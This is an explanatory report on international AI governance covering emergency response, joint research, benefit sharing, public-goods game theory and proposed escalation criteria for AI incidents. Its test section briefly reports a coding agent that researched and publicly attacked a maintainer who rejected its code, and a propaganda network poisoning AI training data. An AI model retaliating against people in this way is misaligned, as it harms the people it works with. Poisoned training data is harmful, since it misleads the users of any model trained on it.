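# Emergency response, joint research and benefit distribution in international AI governance

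## What international bodies for AI are meant to do

International AI governance is the attempt by states to manage artificial intelligence together through treaties, organisations and looser arrangements. Much of the writing on it concerns rules about which systems companies may build, who inspects them, and what happens to a state or company that breaks its commitments. Emergency response, joint research and benefit distribution are three other tasks proposed for international bodies. A body that took them on might warn states of an AI accident and help them respond, run research funded by several countries, or share the technology and its proceeds with countries that do not build it.

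### Regimes and organisations

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies and routines through which states manage a shared matter, whether or not a single treaty covers it. An international organisation is one of the bodies within a regime. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the regime for civil aviation. States signed a convention in 1944, and a United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets technical standards under it and audits how governments apply them. When an airline breaks the rules, member states are expected to close their airspace to it.

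Some organisations are less formal than that agency. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) uses "institution" for formal bodies with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), for small secretariats that serve a single treaty, and for informal groups of governments such as the G7 and the G20. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for many overlapping bodies, none of which has authority over the others. Climate change has one, made up of treaties, a scientific panel, several funds and smaller clubs. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI to get one too, because the problems are too varied and the major powers too divided for a single agency.

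### Why AI raises the question

A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next. The hardware also comes from few places. Companies in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce over 90 percent of specialised AI chips, according to 2024 figures from the Carnegie Endowment. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that no developing country hosted any of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models. It called this only a proxy, because most of those clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs.

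A trained AI system, however, is easy to copy and move. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the system. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret and sell access over the internet, in which case the concern is that someone will steal the weights.

Ho and colleagues conclude from this that a government that regulates its own companies well may still fail to protect its citizens, because a system from another jurisdiction can help someone design a toxic chemical or write malicious software for use anywhere. They also conclude that governments have a reason to regulate less than they otherwise would, since each fears falling behind the others. In the same paper, they argue that poorer countries may miss out on AI's benefits, because private developers may not build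 for their languages and conditions, or may set prices they cannot pay. The Carnegie Endowment reported that about 2.6 billion people had no internet connection, so cheaper models alone would not close the gap.

None of this proves that the world needs a new organisation. Maas and Villalobos describe three alternatives: a large jurisdiction can regulate at home in ways that affect other countries, states can apply existing international law to AI, or existing agencies can extend their mandates. They concede that states have recently tended to favour these routes. Their survey covers only new bodies, so it catalogues what people have wanted to build and is a poor guide to what governments are likely to do.

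### The seven models

The survey collects 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by purpose into seven models, each with precedents from other fields.

| Model | What a body of this kind does | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts agree on, without telling states what to do | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a place to agree on a response and to set informal norms | G7, G20, Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
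| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national policies and helps states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization, World Trade Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stops the production, spread or careless use of something dangerous, by inspection, licensing or export control | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Finds weak points, warns of accidents and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board, UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction |
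| International joint research | Pools money and people to solve a common problem or reach a common goal | The physics laboratory CERN, International Space Station |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology or good to those who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

The last three rows are the three tasks this report covers. In these tasks the body supplies something, such as a warning, a laboratory or a vaccine, whereas in enforcement it constrains what others do. Each row describes a function, and one organisation can perform several. The IAEA, for example, belongs in the fourth row because it inspects nuclear sites, and in the seventh because it keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for states that cannot buy it elsewhere.

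Maas and Villalobos include general work on stability in the emergency row, such as finding the weak points where an accident could spread and keeping armed forces from misreading one another's AI systems. The most relevant functions here are early warning and coordinating the response to an AI incident, which is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. They add a less obvious purpose, the creation of common knowledge. From an official warning, each government learns that there is an emergency and that every other government knows about it too.

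The proposals are spread very unevenly across the table. Some version of an "IAEA for AI" appears in much of the literature, and the survey devotes pages to enforcement schemes, but it lists only two proposals for emergency response. One is a Global Foresight Observatory, meant to prepare governments for the effects of new technologies. The other is a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators and might block uploads of highly dangerous models. Going by the survey's descriptions, both would work mainly before an accident, and neither includes a plan for who would do what during one.

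The gap is real but somewhat smaller than the count of two suggests, because Maas and Villalobos classify each proposal by its main purpose, and emergency work is mostly a secondary function in this literature. Several of the enforcement proposals include emergency warnings. The International Artificial Intelligence Agency proposed by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman would give early notice of emergencies alongside its work on safety standards. Another proposal would alert governments to a dangerous system with a notice modelled on the "red notice" of Interpol, the international police organisation. Maas and Villalobos list a global database of incident reports under scientific consensus.

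There were so few proposals that there was little to criticise, and Maas and Villalobos raise an objection of their own. Once a dangerous system is in use, an international body may be too slow, or its countermeasures too hard to carry out. This is a reasonable guess about institutions nobody has built.

For joint research, by contrast, the survey lists more than ten proposals, from a network of affiliated European laboratories to a shared supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced processors, and reports few sustained critiques. Ho and colleagues worry that an international safety project would draw researchers away from the companies whose systems most need them, and that giving outsiders access to advanced models risks leaks. Two other critics object to the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. They argue that the project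 had one goal, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what theirs is.

Maas and Villalobos conclude that most proposals across all seven models are vague about how the institution would work. Vague plans are hard to criticize, so the shortage of criticism does not necessarily mean approval. "Joint research" also covers schemes with almost nothing in common. They range from researchers in several countries studying safety together and publishing their findings to one multinational facility building the most advanced AI while a global moratorium forbids everyone else to try. Some governments already do safety work through AI safety institutes (some now have other names), which test advanced systems and study their risks. Pooling that work would be a far smaller step than giving one facility a monopoly on building the most advanced AI.

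### How other lists divide the work

The seven models are one way to classify what international AI bodies are meant to do. Ho and colleagues name eight functions in two groups. The first group, science and technology, consists of safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The second, rulemaking and enforcement, consists of setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The Carnegie Endowment lists scientific understanding, common standards, sharing access and benefits, and collective security as its four functions. In its interim report of December 2023, the UN's Advisory Body named seven functions that an international institution might perform. Its final report of September 2024 made seven recommendations.

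All of them include distribution, but they differ on what should be distributed. Ho and colleagues mean access to AI systems, along with the education and infrastructure people need to use them. They do not include income, but Maas and Villalobos cite a proposal that the leading state share the wealth it earns from advanced AI with states that agree not to race it. According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the interim UN report called for international collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent. The final report developed this into proposals for a network of training centres and a global fund for AI. The Advisory Body promised only that the fund would put "a floor under the AI divide", and did not guarantee the kind of computing power that even rich countries struggle to obtain.

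Ho and colleagues and the Carnegie Endowment classify joint research differently. Ho and colleagues divide it into two functions, safety research and the building of frontier systems. In their table matching functions to aims, setting standards gets a "yes" as a means to safe AI, while safety research and joint development each get a "maybe". The Carnegie Endowment does not treat joint research as a separate function. Under scientific understanding, it advises governments to find out first whether existing research leaves a gap, since a laboratory would be expensive. Under benefit sharing, it describes joint research as cooperation between richer and poorer countries.

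The Advisory Body took a similar position. Its "distributed-CERN" is a network of computing centres across many states and regions that would widen access to AI tools and expertise, and it is part of the plan for training. The name can mislead, because CERN exists to advance physics, while research in this network is mainly a means of spreading capability.

Emergency response is the least established of the three. It is absent from the eight functions listed by Ho and colleagues, who call their list non-exhaustive. They come closest when they remark that an international AI developer could use its own systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure or to spot failures in deployed systems. The Carnegie Endowment puts emergency response under collective security, with arms control and export controls, and judges that a global crisis-response mechanism may be more feasible in the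 short term than the other forms of security cooperation. The comparison supports this view, because a warning system requires less of its members. An inspection agency needs a treaty, which the race between the United States and China makes hard to negotiate, and Western export controls would have to deprive China of key technology while still encouraging it to behave responsibly.

The UN's final report gave this task no more weight than the interim report had, and arguably less. The interim report's list included horizon scanning, or continuous monitoring for new risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, that report also cited the Financial Stability Board as a model. The G20 countries created the Board during the financial crisis in 2009 to monitor risks to the financial system as a whole. The final report assigned horizon scanning to a proposed scientific panel, which could issue special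 reports when new risks emerge. The Advisory Body also recommended that governments voluntarily share serious incidents at a policy dialogue held twice a year. Governments could learn from past incidents at these meetings, but the meetings would be too infrequent to provide urgent warnings.

The omission was deliberate. The Advisory Body placed emergency response, along with verification and enforcement, among the "harder functions" that might become necessary if AI's risks grow more acute, and it pointed to the practical difficulty of building large institutions now. Yet the same report states that governance must span the globe to detect and respond effectively to incidents that cross jurisdictions. The omission mattered because the recommendations influenced later UN policy. According to the OECD, they inspired the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024,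 and the panel and the dialogue have since become the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI.

### The tasks in other fields

International bodies already perform all three tasks in fields other than AI. When a disease outbreak threatens to spread between countries, the WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Maas and Villalobos identify this mechanism as a promising model for AI that the proposals they surveyed had not adopted. Besides issuing this public signal, the WHO maintains the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which over 250 technical institutions and networks can help with the response.

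CERN, the world's largest particle physics laboratory, is the usual example of joint research. Its member states pay for it together and share machines that few of them could afford alone.

Gavi is the closest thing to a standard example of benefit distribution. The Gates Foundation, the WHO, the UN Children's Fund and the World Bank founded it in 2000 to expand immunisation in low-income countries. Gavi negotiates prices with vaccine manufacturers or splits the cost with governments, and national health ministries run the programmes alongside the WHO. When makers of the malaria vaccine needed assurance of future sales, Gavi committed funds in advance so that production would continue. The Carnegie Endowment thinks a similar fund could help poorer countries obtain AI systems and build their own, but it expects donors to insist on safeguards that vaccines do not need, because AI can destabilise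 the countries that receive it as well as help them.

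## How operational functions differ from regulation

An international body performs a regulatory function when it sets requirements for states or companies, checks whether they comply, and responds to breaches. It performs an operational function when it supplies something directly, such as a warning, technical help, research, money or access to a technology. The difference is whether the body's act changes what others are permitted to do. If an agency bans the training of AI systems above a certain size, developers under its authority are no longer allowed to train them. If the same agency warns governments that someone has stolen a dangerous model, they may act very differently, but their rights and duties stay the same.

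The definition applies to individual acts, regardless of which organisation performs them or for what purpose. Ho and colleagues divide functions into two groups along similar lines, but they count help with applying standards as rulemaking. Under the definition used here, that help is operational, because training a country's inspectors, for example, does not change what the country may do.

### Five points of comparison

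| | Regulatory function | Operational function |
|---|---|---|
| What the body needs | Authority that others accept, and a way to detect breaches | Money, staff, equipment and information |
| When it acts | Mostly in advance, and again after a breach | Continuously, or when a need arises |
| Whose consent it needs | The states whose behaviour the rule must change | Those who pay and those who receive |
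| How to measure success | Compliance, and whether compliance reduces the harm | What the body delivers, and what difference it makes |
| What failure looks like | States stay out, cheat or weaken the rule | Help is too small, too late or useless |

The economist Scott Barrett examined operational and regulatory cases in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The WHO-led campaign to eradicate smallpox was largely operational. It took about $100 million in outside assistance over roughly ten years and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even with that return, the campaign was short of money. A vote of the WHO's members made about a third of the outside assistance compulsory, but Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". They trickled in even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa.

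Barrett's example of successful regulation is the treaty on pollution from ships. From the 1920s, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers could release near the coast, but nobody could monitor the releases. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to have separate tanks for oil and ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks and turn it away if it did not. By November 2003 the treaty covered almost 97 percent of the world's tonnage, and Barrett describes compliance as perfect. The regulators needed a requirement they could check and the authority to refuse entry, and money was a minor matter.

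Operational functions and regulation depend on the consent of different parties. UN peacekeepers almost always enter a country with the agreement of the main belligerents, and among countries outside the conflict, only permanent members of the Security Council have a veto. The Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, needed the consent of the states that emitted most, but the United States, then the largest emitter, declined to ratify it.

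Compliance can also be a poor measure of success. According to studies that Barrett cites, full compliance with the Kyoto Protocol might not have reduced global emissions, because negotiators had relaxed the limits to win countries' support. Counting what an operational program delivers has the same weakness. The campaign against polio cut paralytic cases from more than 350,000 in 1988 to about 1,900 in 2003, but Barrett thought its economic case depended on whether countries could eventually stop vaccinating.

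Timing separates the two functions least well. A monitoring service works all year, and a regulator can issue an order within hours.

### Barrett's types of global public good

States also have different reasons to take part in operational work than in regulation. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits all countries. Nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's use does not leave less for others. Because a country benefits whether or not it pays, it has a reason to free-ride, which means letting others pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this to AI companies, which bear the cost of safety measures while most of the benefit goes to others. Governments overcome free-riding at home by taxing people, but there is no world government to tax states.

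In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort they depend on. "Single best efforts" need only one state or a small group, "weakest links" depend on the states that contribute the least, and "aggregate efforts" depend on the combined efforts of all states. He gave separate chapters to common standards and to mutual restraint, which he described as "agreeing what states ought not to do". Jonathan Anomaly's 2009 review of the book illustrates single best efforts with a missile system that could divert an asteroid, weakest links with the eradication of polio, and aggregate efforts with slowing climate change.

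### A project that a few states can fund

Suppose a research project costs 100 and its results are worth 30 to each of ten states, for a total benefit of 300. No state will fund the project alone, because it would pay 100 to receive 30. Three states splitting the cost would pay 33.3 each and still lose. Four states are enough, since each would pay 25 and come out 5 ahead, while the other six would receive 30 each and pay nothing.

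Once four states have agreed to pay, none of them has a reason to leave, because the other three would abandon the project and the state that left would lose its gain of 5. None of the other six states has a reason to join, since a fifth member would pay 20 for results it gets anyway. A larger group is less stable. If all ten pay, each contributes 10 and comes out 20 ahead, but any one of them can leave, expect the other nine to carry on at about 11 each, and come out 30 ahead. Members continue to have a reason to leave until only four remain.

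However, no state wants to be one of those four. If every state waits for the others, the project never starts, and no state can improve on that by acting alone. The states therefore need to agree on who pays, but they do not need anyone to police the six that stay out.

In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett describes when states are likely to fund a joint project. Suppose the project costs C and the benefits to the states, from largest to smallest, are B1, B2, …, BN. If B1 > C, the state that gains most will probably pay for everything. If B1 + B2 + … + BN > C > B1, the project is worth doing but needs several funders, and Barrett thinks states will probably fund it together. His examples are CERN, which twenty countries funded at the time, and ITER, an experimental nuclear fusion reactor.

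### A network that needs everyone

Suppose ten states want to monitor AI systems for dangerous incidents, and a gap anywhere makes the whole network useless. Monitoring costs each state 5. It gives each state 8 if all ten take part and nothing otherwise. If all ten take part, each gains 3 overall. A state that dropped out would save 5 but lose 8, so none drops out. If no state is taking part, a state that started alone would spend 5 and get nothing, so none starts. Both outcomes are stable, but every state prefers the one in which all take part.

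Doubt about whether the others will join can keep states from joining. A state does better by joining only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will join is above 62.5 percent. If it treats the nine decisions as independent, it has to be about 95 percent sure of each. An agreement that takes effect only once all ten states have signed would remove most of that doubt without penalties.

Some states may also need money to join. If monitoring costs one poor state 12 instead of 5, that state loses 4 by joining, even when everyone else has joined. The other nine make a combined net gain of 27, so they can afford to cover its loss. Similarly, Barrett concludes that countries' own interests, properly coordinated, should have been enough to eradicate smallpox, except that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease at home.

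### Why restraint is harder

A rule that limits behaviour can fail even if it has the same cost and total benefit as the monitoring network. Suppose ten states agree to limit a risky kind of AI development. Keeping the limit costs each state 5. Each state that keeps it reduces the danger for everyone, which is worth 0.8 to every state, including itself. If all ten keep the limit, each receives a benefit of 8 at a cost of 5, for a net gain of 3.

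But a state that breaks the limit while the other nine keep it receives 7.2 and gives up nothing. Breaking the limit is better by 4.2 whatever the others do. Without enforcement, all ten break it and end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A state that left the monitoring network would destroy the benefit it wanted, whereas a state that breaks the limit alone keeps nine tenths of the benefit.

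States can prevent this by threatening to punish whoever breaks the rule. Barrett argues that the punishment has to outweigh the gain from cheating, and that the threat has to be credible, meaning that the other states would be better off carrying it out than doing nothing. These requirements conflict because severe punishments usually also hurt the states that impose them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, satisfied both. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The treaty took effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Once most countries belonged, a country that stayed out lost more in trade than it saved by free-riding. The treaty turned a prisoners' dilemma into a situation like the monitoring network, in which each state wants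 to join if the others do.

Clever drafting was only part of the reason. Anomaly points out that manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive. Figures in Barrett's chapter support this. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits worth 170 times its costs, whereas an economic model of climate policy put the worldwide ratio at about three to one. Limits on AI development may be closer to the climate case, given the fear of falling behind that Ho and colleagues describe.

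### Which pattern fits which task

Joint research mostly resembles the project that four states can fund. A discovery made once is available to everyone who reads about it, so not every state has to contribute, and fewer than four may be enough. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some leading states could form a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to supply AI safety whatever others do. In the example, a state that valued the results at 120 would pay the whole 100 itself. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may also intensify the race between them, which would offset part of the benefit.

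The pattern fits less well when states do not want to publish what they find. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, so a government may want to share the safety advance but withhold the capability. If the four funders keep the results to themselves, the six others receive nothing, which ends free-riding but also removes most of the global benefit. Economists call this a club good, because members can share it without using it up and can exclude outsiders.

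Detection fits the monitoring network example only to the extent that a single gap ruins the network. If a network of nine states out of ten gives everyone nine tenths of the benefit, the payoffs are the same as in the restraint example, and every state does better by leaving. Real networks probably fall somewhere in between. Leaving out a small country with no large computing centres would matter little unless somebody ran a stolen model there. The example also leaves out what states gain at home from spotting their own incidents. If that gain is worth more than 5 to a state, it will monitor whatever the others do. Similarly, the rich countries had all eliminated smallpox at home before the global campaign began.

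Emergency response combines the two patterns. One good team may be enough to work out how to stop a dangerous system, as with the research project. Applying the fix wherever copies of the system are running is more like the monitoring network, because a single copy left running may be able to start the trouble again.

Someone also has to pay for the team before anyone knows which state will need it. The UN handles a similar problem in peacekeeping by charging all its members according to an agreed scale. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 22 percent more than their share of the regular budget. Barrett thinks assessed payments help because states hold back partly for fear of paying when others do not. But assessing a payment does not guarantee that a state will make it. In May 1999, thirty states had lost their vote in the UN General Assembly because they were too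 far behind on their dues.

### Why benefit sharing is mostly a transfer

Money, computing time and subsidised access to AI systems are not public goods in Barrett's sense. A dollar or an hour of computing that goes to one country cannot go to another, and whoever provides it can withhold it. Published findings and model weights that anyone may download come closer. Blomquist and colleagues report that some writers regard AI technology itself as a global public good, and observe that the US government's January 2025 restrictions on technology transfer work against this.

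In all three numerical examples, the states that paid got something back, but when a rich state pays for a poor one to use AI, most of the gain goes to the recipient. Barrett makes a similar point about Gavi and similar organisations, writing that vaccines against diseases that do not threaten rich countries are largely humanitarian assistance and that international support for them may be fragile.

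Poor countries' claim to a share in AI rests on need or fairness, and calling benefit sharing a public good does not strengthen it. One could argue that rich countries care about poverty, so reducing it benefits them all. Barrett allows for this, and in his book he extends the argument to human rights, because violations also distress people elsewhere. Anomaly objects that if onlookers' distress is what counts, covering up a massacre would do as well as preventing it, and might cost less. The objection applies equally to benefit sharing.

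Some transfers help to supply a public good. The monitoring network, for example, would fail without the payment to the poor state. Members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund of this kind to cover the extra costs that developing countries incurred by complying. It had raised $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote. He advises paying no more than is needed to secure participation, but a body that existed to spread the benefits of AI would want to pay more.

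Gains can also spread without an organization to distribute them. Barrett cites a 1997 estimate that research in industrial countries had raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion through trade and the spread of information. This was equal to almost half of all official development aid in the year the estimate covered.

### Four hard cases

Some proposed arrangements, such as a legal duty to report AI incidents, seem to be both regulatory and operational. The duty is regulatory because a company or state that fails to report breaks a rule. Collecting the reports, checking them and sending out warnings are operational. The history of the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on infectious disease, shows that one part can exist without the other. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the regulations required countries to report only plague, cholera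 and yellow fever, so the Chinese authorities broke no rule by keeping the outbreak secret. Within weeks SARS had spread around the world. The WHO's members later strengthened the rules, but in Barrett's judgement they still failed to supply the surveillance capacity that countries need to notice outbreaks and report them.

The duty and the warning service also give states different incentives. A state that expects to lose trade or reputation by reporting is in the same position as the states in the restraint example, and a better database will not change that.

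An emergency order to shut down an AI system is regulatory, even though it is part of crisis response, because it takes away a company's freedom to run the system. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by the researcher Rumman Chowdhury for a global body that could require changes to generative AI models or halt their use altogether. If that body instead sent engineers to help a company isolate its system at the company's own request, it would be performing an operational function.

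The case is harder to classify when the engineers disable the system against the owner's wishes. They provide containment, but they also take a choice away from the owner, so they need legal authority as well as skill. The UN has experience of intervention both with and without consent. Peacekeepers go in by consent, whereas the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait relied on a Security Council resolution authorising "all necessary means".

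Some proposals for joint research would also ban comparable work outside the project. The research is operational and the ban is regulatory, and they need the consent of different states. In the example with ten states, four can fund a laboratory without asking the other six. To stop the others from building something similar, the four need the agreement of every state able to build a rival, or a way to coerce them. Each of those states has the temptation described in the restraint example.

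A body that gives states access to AI only in exchange for accepting inspection is both supplying the technology and regulating through the inspections. A state can refuse this bargain without breaking any rule, though it goes without the technology. If it accepts and then obstructs the inspectors, it has broken its promise.

Such a bargain may not work. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) studied agreements that make cooperation on trade depend on cooperation over a public good such as a stable climate. They found that this link produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each state wants to take part if enough others do but may otherwise stay out. AI access could have a similar effect only if states valued it highly and could not get it elsewhere, and if the supplier was willing to refuse it. Gavi, for example, tells the countries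 it helps that they must gradually find other funding for their vaccines, but Barrett doubted that it would cut off those that failed to, because it exists to help countries in that position.

A critic could say that these cases show no real distinction between operational functions and regulation. Warnings depend on duties to report, and peacekeeping depends on dues that members must pay. Enforcing a rule also supplies a public good, since all states benefit when one of them punishes a violator, but each would prefer that another do it. The usual reply is that the two functions are separable even when one institution performs both.

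Operational and regulatory functions can support each other and still be separate. One test is whether an operational function still works without the regulatory one. Without a legal duty to report, a warning service would receive less information, but it could still use voluntary reports and its own monitoring. Providing access without inspection would be riskier for the supplier, but the recipients could still use it.

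The exclusive research project and the ban on rival projects can be analyzed separately, but they would be hard to separate politically. Some states would join only because the ban promised to end a dangerous race, and they would not see a laboratory with rivals as the same project. They would negotiate the research and the ban as a package and accept or reject both together.

If punishing a state that cheats counts as supplying a service, as the argument about enforcement assumes, then every regulator is operational and the distinction between the two disappears. Enforcement does cost money, and states do try to leave it to one another, but the punished state did not ask for it. The dues are a better example for the critic, because they show that an operational body may need binding rules for its own members. But those rules cover only who pays, so a group of willing states can adopt them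 and start work, while a limit on dangerous AI development has to include the states that most want to avoid it.

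## When an AI incident becomes an international emergency

Most AI incidents involve one company and perhaps one regulator. An international AI emergency is an incident that needs urgent action by more than one state to limit severe harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a scale from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. On that scale, an incident is contained and recoverable, an emergency moves fast enough to need immediate national or international intervention, and a crisis causes large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors.

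The harm done so far is a poor guide to whether other states need to act. If a medical AI system kills thirty patients in one country, that country may be able to switch it off on its own. The theft of a powerful model's weights may hurt nobody on the day it happens, yet it concerns every country where the thief could run a copy. Whoever decides whether to escalate an incident, meaning to refer it to other states or an international body, therefore has to judge what may happen next, often with incomplete information.

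Gomez and colleagues found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident should be handled internationally. Definitions of "incident" also differ. The OECD reserves the term for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", while the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection of cases, also accepts near misses. Public health, by contrast, has had an agreed procedure for deciding when to escalate an event internationally for about two decades.

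### The WHO's trigger system

Under the International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after SARS, a government decides whether to notify the WHO of an event, and the WHO's Director-General decides whether it is an international emergency.

An annex to the regulations, Annex 2, tells governments when to notify. Smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza and SARS are always notifiable, and a single case is enough. For other events, officials answer four questions:

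- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of these questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment. An unusual outbreak that may spread qualifies even before anyone knows how deadly it is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these rules are valuable because they make escalation mandatory and set a time limit, which creates common knowledge while the facts are still uncertain.

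Most notifications never lead to a declared emergency. Before declaring one, the Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether the event is extraordinary, threatens other states through international spread and may need a coordinated response. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, but governments can ignore them.

COVID-19 exposed weaknesses at both stages. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The regulations let it follow up such reports without waiting for a formal notification. The WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to advise a declaration. It found the choice between emergency and no emergency too restrictive and asked for an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30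 January, when there were 98 known cases outside China.

An independent panel that later reviewed the response thought the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January. It was more troubled that after the declaration many governments waited through February to see how the disease would develop. The declaration came about a week late, but governments then lost a month by not acting on it, so a better trigger would have fixed only the smaller delay. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning for AI. Its case studies suggest that governance built in a crisis works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist.

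### Eight criteria for AI

Gomez and colleagues designed a comparable procedure for AI. They reviewed AI laws and the incident rules used in health, finance, cybersecurity, nuclear energy and aviation, listed 27 possible factors, and kept eight. An assessor works through these in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" starts an international response, "alert" sends other countries information or offers support, and "discard" means no international action follows.

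| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was an AI system part of the cause? | If no, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules exclude this field, such as military use? | The framework itself excludes no field |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken dangerous model weights that nobody has confirmed as contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene, correct or shut down the system? | If yes to any, escalate |
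| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If yes, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Has harm of any recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If yes, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions, or is it still spreading across borders? | Escalate or alert, as explained below |
| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | If yes, escalate |
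| 8. Near miss | Would the averted harm have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure occur elsewhere? | If yes to both, alert; otherwise discard |

If it is unclear whether AI was involved, the assessor keeps the case open while gathering evidence. This follows public health practice, where a government can notify the WHO of an outbreak before anyone has confirmed its cause.

The immediate triggers correspond to the WHO's list of always-notifiable diseases. Gomez and colleagues justify them by three conditions that hold at once: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger developing and the harm it does. A company may know that someone has stolen its model, but it will not see what the thief does with it. Chatham House similarly proposes agreeing on "red lines" in advance, so that crossing one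 activates a protocol even without a comprehensive treaty.

The time window for a pattern of incidents depends on what they have in common. It is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, and 60 days for similar uses or similar groups of victims. It is 90 days when different models independently show the same behaviour, because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate.

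Under the spread criterion, the assessor escalates an incident once harm is confirmed in two jurisdictions. If the harm has reached only one jurisdiction but is still spreading along a route that crosses borders, the assessor escalates if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise sends an alert.

To judge permanence, Gomez and colleagues use a number D between 0 and 1 for the share of the damage that nobody can undo. The assessor estimates it for four stages of recovery, which are stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring society, including public trust. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for the technical and social stages too, because both depend on it. The overall damage is then

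I = (C × N × D) + Cr,

where C is the cost for each person or organisation affected, N is how many there are, and Cr is the cost of reaching a new normal state. Suppose an incident costs 1,000 hospitals $2 million each, a quarter of the damage is permanent, and adapting costs $100 million. The result is $600 million.

Nobody can calculate this in the first hours, so the assessor starts from the highest value of D that fits the early reports and lowers it as more information comes in. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, which holds that it is worth preserving an option until more is known if a wrong decision would permanently eliminate it. In practice, the criterion depends only on whether any of the harm is irreversible, so the exact value of D rarely affects the outcome.

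### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to variants with some of the facts changed. Five incidents escalated. In one, state-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. A third involved psychological harm among chatbot users. The other two involved Russian propaganda. In one, military intelligence funded a campaign, and in the other, the Pravda network used more than 280 websites to feed pro-Kremlin material into AI training data.

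Two incidents led to an alert. In one, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

They discarded three cases. In the first, police in India had stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In the second, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's conversations before he or she attacked a school in Canada, and the company had not alerted the authorities. AI was a missed chance to detect that attack, not a cause of it. The third was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets.

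That last result does not follow from the framework as written. Gomez and colleagues say the framework excludes no field, yet they discarded the case because of a military exclusion. They estimated that the case would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten, and they suggest a way to refer such cases elsewhere. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the same entry from the AI Incident Database.

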